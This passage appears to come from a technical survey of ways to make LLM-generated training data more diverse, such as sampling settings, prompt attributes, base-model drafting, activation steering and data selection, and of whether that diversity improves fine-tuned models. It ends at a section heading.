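The topic of a text often depends on only a few tokens, and the model may strongly prefer one option for them. Suppose a model writing a maths problem chooses shopping as the subject with probability 0.90, nine other subjects with probability 0.01 each, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens with a combined probability of 0.01. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the nine other subjects' share of draws from 9% to 23%, but it also increases the unsuitable tokens' share from 1% to 26%, so the text becomes unusable before the topics are evenly spread.

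Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that in 14 models, valid but rare tokens rank among invalid ones, so no probability cutoff separates them. In one test, they restricted a model's first two tokens to those a judge had marked as leading to valid text. The average embedding distance between responses was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary sampling method, though results varied a lot. The model could produce varied responses, but adjusting temperature and cutoffs did not reliably elicit them.

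Raising the temperature also did little to improve a real training set. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) generated coding questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the average similarity between questions from 0.45 to 0.37. But it also made the questions easier to tell from real ones. The share of trials in which GPT-4o failed to pick out the generated question fell from 53% to 33%. The model fine-tuned on the more varied questions scored 20.1%, compared with 22.9% for the model fine-tuned on the less varied ones.

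### Varying the request

To cover more topics, a developer can change the request each time. Many pipelines do this by including a few examples drawn at random from a seed set. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write 1,000 maths problems, with three seeds in each request, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them. As the seed set grew from 3 examples to 3,000, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, rose from 17.8% to about 33%. Most of the gain came with the first 100 seeds. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that crowdworkers cost $1.30 per example, so 100 seeds would cost $130, although experts in a specialised field would charge much more.

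A developer who lacks enough real examples can list attributes such as topic, length, tone and persona, and draw a new combination for each request. *CircuitSynth* (2026) describes a more systematic method called TreeSynth, which repeatedly splits the subject area into a tree of smaller categories and samples from its leaves. The tree helps the generator reach rare categories but works badly when categories overlap.

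Some attributes change only the surface of the text. When Zhu, Asawa and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas, the average similarity of its maths problems fell from 0.43 to 0.31, but they noticed that the problems differed mostly in the stories around the calculations. The trained model improved by only about two points.

Surface differences can still matter when they match differences among real users. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) studied intent classification, in which a model assigns each user message to one of a fixed set of purposes, such as changing a booking. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 1,000 dialogues under each of four conditions, using only definitions of the purposes. Topic attributes set details such as the destination and the number of travellers. Style attributes made the simulated user write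 formally, in keywords, in slang or aggressively. The researchers trained two classifiers on each set and tested them on a company's trip-planning dialogues and on SGD, a public dataset.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attributes in the request | Llama-3.2-1B, trip planning | Llama-3.2-1B, SGD | DistilRoBERTa, trip planning | DistilRoBERTa, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 74.8 | 63.4 | 79.5 |
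| Topic | 71.5 | 76.6 | 59.5 | 76.4 |
| Style | 75.1 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 81.3 |
| Topic and style | 72.2 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 78.5 |

Style attributes gave better results than topic attributes in all four columns, and topic attributes made DistilRoBERTa perform worse than no attributes. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute this to false cues. If the generator writes every cancellation request as a polite full sentence, a classifier can learn to recognise the politeness instead of the request, and then fail when a user types "cancel flight".

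To test the explanation, they kept generated data for only two purposes and used human-written messages for all the others. The average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for those two purposes fell from 0.84 to 0.38. The classifier had apparently learned that text in the generator's style belonged to one of the two. Developers who mix human and generated data therefore do risk this problem, but this test was more extreme than the experiment in the table, where every class was generated.

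For DistilRoBERTa, cleaning the data helped almost as much as style. The researchers had GPT-4.1 check the label of every user message and dropped the messages whose labels it disagreed with. Without any attributes, this brought accuracy to 66.1% on trip planning and 80.8% on SGD. Adding style attributes to a request takes almost no extra compute. Restyling finished dialogues was usually less effective than adding the attributes to the request, and one restyling model changed the user's intent in 7.4% of cases. The study covers one generator and one task, so it doesn't establish that style matters more than topic for other tasks, such as maths.

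Stolte and Fetzer (2026), in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, varied many attributes at once when generating German conversations between clinicians and patients about sexually transmitted infections. The conversations were for training a model to fill in a medical record. They created each record first and then a conversation to match it, so the correct record for each conversation was known. For the varied set, they also sampled a conversation type, a style, a patient profile, two personas and an order of topics, among other settings. Each conversation cost less than one cent to generate.

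They measured variety with the participation ratio, which estimates how many equally strong, independent directions the embeddings vary in. For 51 conversations, the ratio was 9.2 in the plain set and 23.3 in the varied set. Mean pairwise distance was misleading here, since it was slightly higher for the plain set (0.089 against 0.076).

Stolte and Fetzer then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 51 conversations from each set. Before training, the model filled in 52.5% of fields correctly. The plain set raised this by 5.0 points and the varied set by 12.3. The difference of 7.3 points had a bootstrap interval of 4.5 to 10.4, and the model trained on varied data did better on 22 of the 28 test conversations.

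That interval reflects only the choice of test conversations, and there was only one training run per set. The plain set also used an older version of the record format. People acted out the test conversations, but the scripts were generated with the same settings as the varied set, which may have favoured the model trained on that set. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the 7.3 points came from variety.

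### Asking for several candidates

Another remedy is to ask for several examples in one call, so that the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. If a model always gave its most likely response, five separate requests for a joke would return the same joke five times, but one request for five jokes would return five different ones. Verbalized sampling adds a request for probabilities, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". Zhang and colleagues argue that this prompts the model to approximate the wider distribution it learned in pretraining. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they are not the probabilities it samples from. A developer can also ask for responses with a stated probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied results.

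In *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions per prompting method. Another model wrote all the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each dataset. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

| Request | Questions from GPT-4.1 | Questions from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% | 32.8% |
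| One question per call | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| Five questions per call | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Five with probabilities | 37.3% | 34.9% |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 38.2% | 36.7% |

Training on questions written one at a time made the models worse on average. Asking for a plain list accounts for more than half of the improvement from verbalized sampling with GPT-4.1, and for most of it with Gemini. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. But plain lists don't always produce better training data. When Zhu, Asawa and colleagues switched GPT-4o from single examples to lists, the trained model's accuracy rose on two tasks and fell on two others.

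Lists save money on instructions and seeds, since 1,000 questions at five per call need only 200 calls. Generating the list over several turns saves less, because the model has to reread a growing conversation. Quality also drops if the list is too long. In creative writing, the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered a judge's quality scores by about 4 points for smaller models and 3 for larger ones. Having the model reason before writing the list removed most or all of the loss but required more output.

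### Drafting with a base model

If later training made the generator repetitive, a developer can go back to the base model, meaning the pretrained model before that training. Base models write more varied text but follow instructions poorly. BARE, short for Base-Refine, combines the two kinds of model:

1. The base model sees three real examples and continues with a new one. It does this independently for every example, at a temperature of 0.7.
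2. An instruction-tuned model edits each draft, correcting errors and unclear wording without changing its theme.

Maths problems written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an average similarity to one another of 0.42 when the model was instruction-tuned and 0.31 when it was the base model. Editing improved the base model's drafts and left their average similarity at 0.31.

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and fine-tuned a small model on them. The table shows the trained models' accuracy in percent. Llama models with 70 billion parameters generated the data, and in the last column GPT-4o edited the drafts.

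| Task (number of test questions) | No fine-tuning | Instruction-tuned only | Base only | BARE | BARE with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths (500) | 21.8 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Predicting the output of code tests (442) | 18.6 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA, general questions (100) | 33 | 55 | 53 | 54 | 56 |
| PubMedQA, medical questions (100) | 53 | 73 | 73 | 79 | 63 |

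BARE succeeded most clearly on maths, where using it with GPT-4o beat training on 1,000 real examples, which gave 26.6%. On the code task, the base model's outputs were less varied than the instruction-tuned model's because it copied phrases from the three examples. With 8-billion-parameter generators, BARE did help on code (28.1% against 20.6%) and on HotpotQA (58% against 49%), so the benefit depends on the models as well as the task.

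The paper's headline 101% improvement on GSM8K comes from comparing scores of 35.8% and 17.8%. That comparison changes the editor as well as the drafter, and another table gives 22.4% instead of 17.8% for the instruction-tuned dataset. A better comparison keeps the editing step and has the instruction-tuned model write the drafts, which gave 25.4% with Llama as the editor and 30.8% with GPT-4o. Using a base model for the drafts instead raised these scores by 4.4 and 5.0 points. With 500 test questions, the standard error of each difference is about three points if the scores are independent. Base-model drafts probably help, but a good editor accounts for much of the gain.

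BARE needs two calls per example and access to a base model, which many companies don't offer. It is most useful when there are few seed examples. With 100 or more, the instruction-tuned model on its own did about as well on GSM8K.

### Steering the generator's activations

A developer with access to a model's weights can also change its internal state as it writes. Each layer of the model represents the text as a vector of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector $v$ at one layer:

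$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ the strength. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, made a "quality" vector for each of 11 languages. They ran human-written sentences through the model, then the same sentences after machine translation into another language and back, and took the difference between the average activations. Adding this vector should push the generator towards text that resembles human writing.

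Four models generated small datasets for sentiment and topic classification, and a classifier was trained on each. Steering the generators at an early layer raised the average F1 score by 2.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the generator, or by 1.7 to 3.0 points when the prompt already contained human examples. Both ranges use the best of four steering strengths for each language and task, chosen on validation data. Without examples in the prompt, steering improved scores for 43 of the 44 combinations of generator and language, but for only 35 when all languages used the same strength.

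The effect on diversity was less consistent. With examples in the prompt, steering with the quality vector changed average embedding distance by between −45% and +23%, depending on the generator and the layer. Classifiers still improved slightly on average at the setting with the 45% drop, so greater variety can't fully explain the gains.

Steering takes little extra compute, but seeds and attributes are easier to try first because finding a suitable steering layer and strength requires generating and testing several datasets. The useful strengths were between 25 and 100 for Gemma models and between 1 and 4 for Llama models, which often produced repetitive or empty text at the higher values. A judge model also rated much of the steered text slightly lower for fluency and correct labels.

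### Removing duplicates

Every generation method produces some examples that repeat others. Self-Instruct (2022) kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures shared sequences of words, was below 0.7 against every earlier instruction. Filters like this take little compute, but they miss a maths problem repeated with new names and a new setting. Comparing embeddings catches more rewordings, though it can also delete problems that look alike but need different reasoning. Developers sometimes paraphrase examples instead of deleting them, which also has risks.

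Filtering scenarios before writing the full text avoids generating texts that would then be rejected. Stolte and Fetzer describe MedSynth, a medical dataset whose developers generated a full dialogue from a planned scenario only if at least four of the scenario's thirteen variables differed from those already selected.

Filtering finished examples takes more requests per new idea as the dataset fills up. With the generator that has 200 equally likely ideas, finding the first 180 takes about 456 requests on average, and finding the last 20 takes another 720. Filtering also cannot add ideas that the generator never writes, so when most new examples are duplicates, changing the request or adding another generator is better than continuing to sample.

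## Testing whether a more varied training set improves task performance

If a model trained on a varied dataset does better than one trained on a less varied dataset, that doesn't by itself show that variety helps, because the varied set may also have longer responses, harder questions or fewer mistakes. In the BARE experiments, for instance, a better editor accounted for much of a gain that seemed to come from more varied drafts.

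### Designing a fair test

A fair test changes the diversity of the training set and holds constant everything else that affects performance. The number of examples is the easiest of these to hold constant, and it matters a lot. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, without repeating any, lowered the loss on held-out text by about 20% for a leasing dataset and 8% for a security dataset. The reductions were similar for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. If the more varied training set is also larger, a gain like this would be wrongly attributed to diversity.

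Two training sets with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. A judge model's preference for long responses can then determine which set scores higher. Training software also often packs several short examples into one sequence, and as Cui, Cui and colleagues point out in *H-MSAE* (2026), the number of training steps then depends on the length of the selected examples.

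Quality is harder to equalise. Using one generator for every response removes the largest differences, but a generator makes more mistakes on some topics than on others. If the varied set covers more of the difficult topics, it will also contain more errors.

A developer could run the test like this:

1. Generate a pool much larger than the training set, for example 100,000 prompts, and have one generator answer all of them with the same settings.
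2. Sort the examples into bins by response length and by a quality score. Separately, group them by topic.
3. Draw training sets of 10,000 examples, taking the same number from each bin every time, but using 50 topic groups for some sets, 500 for others and 5,000 for the rest. Add some random sets as a control.
4. Draw several sets at each level, with different topics each time, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. Train on every set for the same number of steps.
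5. Score the models on held-out tasks, some close to the pool and some further away. Use tasks with known answers, or a judge unrelated to the generator.

Repeated runs matter because many reported differences are only one to three points. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging three runs for each training set reduces it to 0.8 points.

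No published study meets all these conditions. The NovelSum experiments, for instance, relied heavily on copied examples, which few developers would train on.

### Varying topics, tags and tokens

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared variety in prompts with variety in responses. They collected 117,000 prompts from four public datasets, discarded the original responses and had Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron write new ones, which made quality more even. They then drew sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each.

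They controlled diversity at three levels:

- **Topics.** They clustered the texts by embedding, which gave about 2,000 clusters. A more diverse set draws on more of them.
- **Tags.** A language model labelled each text with short descriptions of its purpose, such as "spelling and grammar check". Merging similar labels left about 5,000. A more diverse set covers more of them.
- **Tokens.** They counted how many different tokens a set contains, considering only tokens that occur between 10 and 500 times in the pool. More common tokens are mostly articles, prepositions and word endings, and rarer ones are mostly names and typing errors.

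They applied each method to the prompts and, separately, to the responses. For each of the six combinations and each size, they built usually seven datasets, ranging from the lowest diversity the method could reach (0%) to the highest (100%). A judge model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two are equally good.

They then fitted a straight line to each series. The slope for token variety in responses at 30,000 examples was 0.1006, so each additional percentage point of diversity added about a tenth of a point to the score, or about 10 points from 0% to 100% diversity. The table gives each slope as the change in score over this full range.

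| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in prompts | +2.37 | +1.67 | +1.45 |
| Tags in prompts | +4.93 | +3.75 | +2.07 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Topics in responses | +0.73 | +0.97 | +0.59 |
| Tags in responses | +3.61 | +1.71 | +2.00 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.35 | +6.68 | +10.06 |

More varied topics and tags helped at every size, though usually by only a few points. Their effect on the prompt side shrank as the sets grew. One likely reason is that a set of 30,000 examples has to draw on many topics to reach that size, so even its 0% setting is fairly diverse. The same percentage therefore doesn't represent the same level of diversity across sizes or methods.

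Greater token variety improved performance when it was in the responses but reduced it when it was in the prompts. Li and colleagues note that SFT trains the model only on response tokens, and they suggest that a wider range of these tokens reduces overfitting. For prompts, they suspect that models need to see the same instruction wording repeatedly to learn to follow it. Another possibility is that maximising token variety selects long or odd prompts, such as ones with pasted documents.

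"Response variety" here means pooled diversity, the variety across all the responses in a training set. Each prompt had only one response, so a set was more varied when it included prompts whose answers needed unusual vocabulary. The experiment doesn't test whether several different responses to the same prompt would improve task performance.

Nemotron, which wrote the training responses, was also the judge in this experiment. Judges can favour text that resembles their own, but both models in every comparison had learned from Nemotron's responses, so a general preference for its style should largely cancel out unless models learned that style better from the more varied sets. In a check on 500 comparisons, Nemotron reversed GPT-4 Turbo's verdict in only 8%. Two other judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, also gave higher scores as token variety in responses increased. Scores on MMLU and LiveBench,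 benchmarks that need no judge model, also rose with token variety when Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the 10,000-example sets. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Response length is a more serious problem. Across the 10,000-example datasets, average response length had a correlation of 0.73 with the score, while the highest correlation for any diversity measure was 0.58, for the entropy of the response tokens. The method for choosing varied tokens also favours long responses, because it adds credit for every mid-frequency token a response contains.

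Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with responses of about 500 tokens at every level of diversity. The score rose about as much as before, which is good evidence that length does not explain the 5-point gain from token variety in responses at 10,000 examples. They report this control only for that gain, not for the 10-point gain at 30,000 examples or the gains from topics and tags.

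It is also unclear why token variety works. When Li and colleagues counted whole words instead of tokens, scores no longer clearly rose with diversity. They conclude that diversity has to be measured in the units the model processes. Yet selecting data with Llama-2's tokenizer still improved Llama-3-8B, which splits text differently, although the results were less stable.

### Drawing subsets from one generated pool

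Jung and colleagues, who developed G-Vendi, tested a case closer to that of a developer whose whole dataset is LLM-generated. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). They drew 300 subsets from these two pools, at fixed sizes between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the maths subsets and a DeBERTa classifier on the inference subsets.

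On seven benchmarks per task that differed from the seed examples, models trained on more diverse subsets did clearly better. A diverse set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000. But on the test questions of GSM8K and MATH, the two datasets that had supplied the maths seeds, size mattered more. Very low diversity still hurt, but beyond a moderate level, extra diversity did not reliably help. A developer whose users will ask questions much like the seeds may therefore gain more from adding examples than from increasing their variety.

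The pattern also appeared in larger models. The researchers trained three other models on five of the 10,000-example maths subsets, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on unseen benchmarks differed by up to 25.4% depending on the training subset.

Using the same generator and procedure for every subset kept quality similar, but the subsets may still have differed in error rate or length. The benefit also depended on the kind of variety. The gap between varied reasoning and varied personas grew with the size of the dataset. With 50,000 examples, training on varied reasoning reached 63% of the reference model's accuracy, compared with 42% for varied personas.

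Jung and colleagues also tested how performance changes as the generated dataset grows. With ordinary few-shot prompts, performance stopped improving somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples. Adding personas helped below 5,000 examples, but performance soon levelled off at about the same level as with ordinary prompts. Their alternative, Prismatic Synthesis, clusters the existing examples by gradient, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall into clusters with few examples. Models trained on its data continued to improve beyond 100,000 examples.

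### An earlier experiment on pretraining data

In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024), Chen, Waheed and colleagues pretrained models on different sets of generated text, then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data. Their results before and after fine-tuning show how the effects of pretraining diversity carry over to the fine-tuned models, but not what a more varied SFT dataset would do.

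They measured diversity with the LLM cluster score, which relies on a language model to decide how texts differ:

1. Show the model five random texts and ask for three to five attributes (such as subject or style) and scoring criteria that would distinguish them. Repeat this 100 times.
2. Have the model collect the most frequent attributes and criteria and summarise them.
3. Show the model ten random texts and have it sort them into clusters by these criteria, with a reason for each cluster.
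4. Have the model check each cluster against its reason, and discard those that don't hold up.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 5,000 groups of ten and average the results.

The score is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{S_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of groups, $C_i$ the number of clusters in group $i$, and $S_i$ the number of texts per cluster. If ten texts form five clusters of two, the group scores $5/2 = 2.5$. If they form two clusters of five, it scores $2/5 = 0.4$. The score can pick up differences in style or audience that an n-gram count would miss, but it needs thousands of model calls.

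Chen and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus generated text. GPT-4o wrote most of the generated text, starting from topics extracted from Wikipedia. Average accuracy on eight question-answering benchmarks rose with diversity, as measured by the cluster score, both before and after fine-tuning. For the smaller model, accuracy before fine-tuning levelled off as diversity increased, but accuracy after fine-tuning kept rising.

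In the first experiment, the researchers used 100,000 or 300,000 topics and generated 10, 20 or 30 texts about each. More topics generally gave better models. More texts per topic helped at first, then made little difference or reduced accuracy. But the datasets ranged from 0.58 billion to 4.43 billion tokens, and they weighted each one to count as 4.5 billion. Training therefore went through the smallest dataset almost eight times and the largest about once, so repetition could explain part of the advantage of having more topics.

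The cluster score is also poorly suited to this comparison. With 100,000 equally common topics, only about two of the 5,000 groups of ten would, on average, contain two texts on the same topic, and with 300,000 topics, fewer than one would. The differences in score must reflect broader similarities between texts, and it isn't obvious why a larger random sample of topics would change those.

Next, they varied the instructions to the generator. Asking for four styles, such as a blog post or an academic textbook, gave better results than topics alone, and adding personas gave the best results. Letting GPT-4o combine several topics in one text lowered the cluster score again. Personas may have helped here but not in Jung and colleagues' maths experiment because varied audiences and subjects matter more for general text than for maths.

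The final experiment varied the ratio of real to generated text for the 350-million-parameter model, using one set of 12.9 billion generated tokens. Accuracy generally improved as the amount of generated text used in training rose from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, then dropped sharply once generated tokens outnumbered the 34 billion real ones. At the highest amount, 50 billion, the model saw each generated text about four times, so the experiment can't separate the harm of too much generated text from the harm of repetition.

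### Trading quality against diversity

Within a fixed budget, choosing more varied examples usually means accepting some worse ones. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, made this trade-off adjustable with a method called QDIT. It measures how well a selection $A$ covers the full pool $V$:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v)$$

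For every prompt in the pool, the formula finds the most similar selected prompt and adds up the similarities. QDIT then builds the selection one example at a time, always choosing the example $a$ with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\, d(a \mid A) + \alpha\, q(a)$$

where $d(a \mid A)$ is the improvement in coverage from adding $a$, and $q(a)$ is its quality score. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 selects on quality alone, and setting it to 0 selects on coverage alone.

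The researchers applied QDIT to five datasets and trained LLaMA-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 selected examples. Selecting on quality alone raised the average score from a reward model by 11.6% compared with random selection. Selecting for diversity as well raised the average by only another 1.5%, but it raised the score on the worst tenth of test instructions by 5.2% and hardly changed the score on the best tenth. A plausible explanation is that a more varied set is more likely to contain an example close to an unusual request. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best, and performance fell substantially at 0.1, where selection depended mostly on coverage.

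These were small gains on a 2023 model, but Cui and colleagues have since retested QDIT on newer models. They selected 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public mixture of about 939,000, and fine-tuned three Qwen3 models. Their own method, H-MSAE, uses a small neural network to find recurring concepts in the embeddings, then selects high-quality examples that cover many of them. They also tested ZIP, which selects examples that are hard to compress. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks, with objective and judged benchmarks weighted equally.

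| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| ZIP | 43.0 | 54.2 | 51.3 |
| QDIT | 45.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| All of Tulu 3 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |

QDIT beat random selection at every size, while ZIP, which targets variety in wording, did worse than random selection. Each result comes from a single run. The 8B model trained on random data scored only 70% on GSM8K, while every other 8B model scored at least 80%, so its low average may partly reflect an unlucky run.

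The table also can't show how much of the gain came from diversity, because both QDIT and H-MSAE select for quality as well. Cui and colleagues measured both properties for some of the selections. H-MSAE's examples had an average quality score 30% higher than random ones, but their embeddings were only about 1% more diverse. MIG, another selection method, chose examples that were less diverse than random ones and still produced better models. So much of the advantage probably came from quality.

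A version of H-MSAE without quality scores or length limits shows the effect of coverage more clearly. With this version, the 1.7B model averaged 45.1, compared with 43.3 for random selection, although the training schedules differed. The full method scored 46.8 on the same schedule as the reduced version. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also found that diversity added to the gain from data selection but was not required for it. Removing either of the selection method's two diversity steps lowered scores, but the selected examples still beat the full dataset.

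### When random selection is enough

Selecting for diversity may add nothing if the pool is already varied, because a random sample will be varied too. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, found this on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and common sense. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of each set. Their coverage method divides the examples into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then takes one at random from each. It rarely did better than random selection, although its results improved more steadily as the selection grew.

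Methods that selected the most difficult examples often did worse than random selection. To find out why, Pandia and colleagues compared each selection's distribution over clusters with that of the full dataset. Accuracy was lower the more the two distributions differed, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Poor coverage is therefore a likely reason for the failures, but the difficult examples may also have been mislabelled or confusing, and the researchers do not settle the cause.

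Coverage helped more on a 50,000-example sample of Tulu 3, which mixes many subjects and tasks. Pandia and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 25% of the sample and tested general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH) and programming (HumanEval). Coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three, with an average advantage of 0.7 points. The advantage was most consistent on MMLU, where training on 5% of the data gave 62.6% with coverage and 61.2% with random selection. On HumanEval, coverage scored 4.7 points lower than random selection at 5% of the data and 2.7 points higher at 25%. The paper's claim that coverage outperforms all other methods on Tulu 3 is too strong for these results.

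More variety can also make a model worse. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built datasets for training models to reason about maths, code and science. For each experiment, they generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses except when they were testing other generators. They first trained on each source of questions separately, then compared mixtures. Using only the best one or two sources gave better results than mixing the best 8 or 16.

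The additional sources were also weaker, so this test did not isolate the effect of diversity. For example, training on questions from one code source gave an average of 27.5% on code benchmarks, while training on questions from another gave only 7.0%. When the number of examples is fixed, each question from a weak source replaces one from a strong source. Before adding a source for variety, a developer can train a model on a sample from that source alone, and leave the source out if the model does badly on the target task.

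## Checking that the added variety still resembles the task

A generator can make a dataset more varied by writing text unlike anything the trained model will encounter in use. Diversity scores don't reveal this problem. Distinct-n, for example, increases as much with irrelevant wording as with useful wording. Researchers call a systematic difference between training and test data a distribution shift. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of distribution shift from those of diversity, but parts of their paper support different conclusions.

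### Seven levels of diversity

The experiments used two tasks. In NarrativeQA, a model answers questions about a long story. In ROCStories, it reads the first four sentences of a short story about everyday life and writes the fifth. GPT-4o generated training data for both tasks from prompts that included real examples.

NarrativeQA questions have to fit an existing text, so the researchers controlled diversity through repetition. GPT-4o wrote about 30 question-and-answer pairs for each text. The researchers then replaced some pairs with paraphrases of others, so that each repeated question appeared in five wordings. The least diverse set had about six questions per text, each in five wordings, and the most diverse set had no paraphrases.

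The datasets generated for ROCStories differed in their number of topics. GPT-4o listed 10,000 topics, and each story prompt included one that was drawn at random from a subset of the list. Every dataset had 30,000 stories, so a subset of 20 topics gave about 1,500 stories per topic, while the full list gave about three.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on each set. They measured the sets' diversity with distinct-5 and scored the models by their loss on real test examples. Unlike Guo and colleagues, who trained a chain of models recursively, they did a single round of training on generated text.

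On both tasks, loss fell as diversity rose, but every generated set gave a higher loss than a real training set of the same size. For questions, even the most diverse generated set was less varied than the real data, which could explain the gap. For stories, generated sets that were more varied than the real data still gave a higher loss.

### How much the distribution shift explains

Zhu and colleagues blame distribution shift for the poor results on stories. GPT-4o's endings differed in length from the real ones, even though the prompt asked it to match them. The topics also included "Demon King", "Espionage" and "Dystopia", which are an odd fit for stories about everyday life. Zhu and colleagues also report the KL divergence between each generated set and the real data as evidence of the shift.

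| Diversity level | Paraphrases per 30 questions | KL divergence, questions | Story topics | KL divergence, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 30 | 0.0057 | 20 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.0078 | 100 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0089 | 300 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.0088 | 1,000 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0111 | 3,000 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0095 | 6,000 | 2.76 |
| 6 (highest) | 0 | 0.0099 | 10,000 | 3.02 |

The story sets are much further from the real data than the question sets, which fits the explanation. However, the researchers don't say how they calculated these figures. The figures for questions are also hard to reconcile with their conclusion, based on a plot of embeddings, that the generated questions cover only a small part of the real distribution. If text is spread evenly over a fraction $f$ of the real distribution, its KL divergence from that distribution is $-\ln f$, so a value of 0.01 would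 mean that the generated questions cover 99% of it. The KL figures and the plot must therefore describe different properties of the text.

The divergence figures also don't explain why loss fell as diversity rose within the story series. Divergence rises from 2.45 at the lowest diversity level to 3.02 at the highest, and its rank correlation with diversity is 0.86. If this growing shift had been the main influence, loss would have risen too. Distribution shift may still explain why generated stories are worse than real ones. The likely reason that varied generated stories are better than repetitive ones is that 1,500 stories on one topic repeat each other a lot, and reducing that repetition helped more than the extra shift hurt.

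Shift and diversity are also confounded in this experiment, because once a dataset is broader than the real data, adding topics that the real data lacks increases both. A researcher could separate them by keeping the number of topics fixed and varying how closely the generated stories imitate real ones, but Zhu and colleagues didn't run that test.

### Mixing generated and real data

The researchers also replaced part of a real training set with examples from the most diverse generated set, keeping the total at about 20,000. On both tasks and with all three models, loss rose with the share of generated data, and replacing just 10% was enough to raise it. But the experiment shows only that the generated examples were less useful than the real ones they replaced. To find out whether the generated examples did harm, the researchers would have needed to train on the remaining 90% of the real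 data alone.

A developer with little real data would add generated examples to the real ones instead of replacing them. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 2,204 real questions and 2,000 real stories. Adding generated questions generally reduced the loss, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again when about 80% of the data was generated. Adding generated stories gradually raised the loss, even though it made the training set more diverse.

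The less diverse generated questions helped more than the more diverse ones, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the less diverse sets also contained more real content, since the paper's notation suggests that the paraphrases were of real questions.

The abstract draws a general warning from these experiments: "highly diverse generated data has a negative impact". The separate results support it only in part:

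- When models trained on generated data alone, the main experiment found that more diversity reduced the loss on both tasks. This contradicts the warning.
- When generated questions supplemented a small real set, less diverse data worked better. This is the best support for the warning.
- When generated stories supplemented a small real set, loss rose. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, so it says little about diversity.
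- When they repeated the main experiment with 5 to 25 questions per text, more diversity made the 124-million-parameter model worse. The 1-billion-parameter model first improved and then declined.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with long texts and that varied questions make the task harder. That is plausible, but the same small model had improved with diversity in the main experiment, which used about 30 questions per text. The paper describes the two sets of results as similar and doesn't explain the reversal. More diverse question sets also tended to have longer answers, which is another possible cause. The warning therefore rests mainly on results from small models answering questions about long texts, which is too narrow a basis for applying it to generated data in general.

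### Why the choice of score matters

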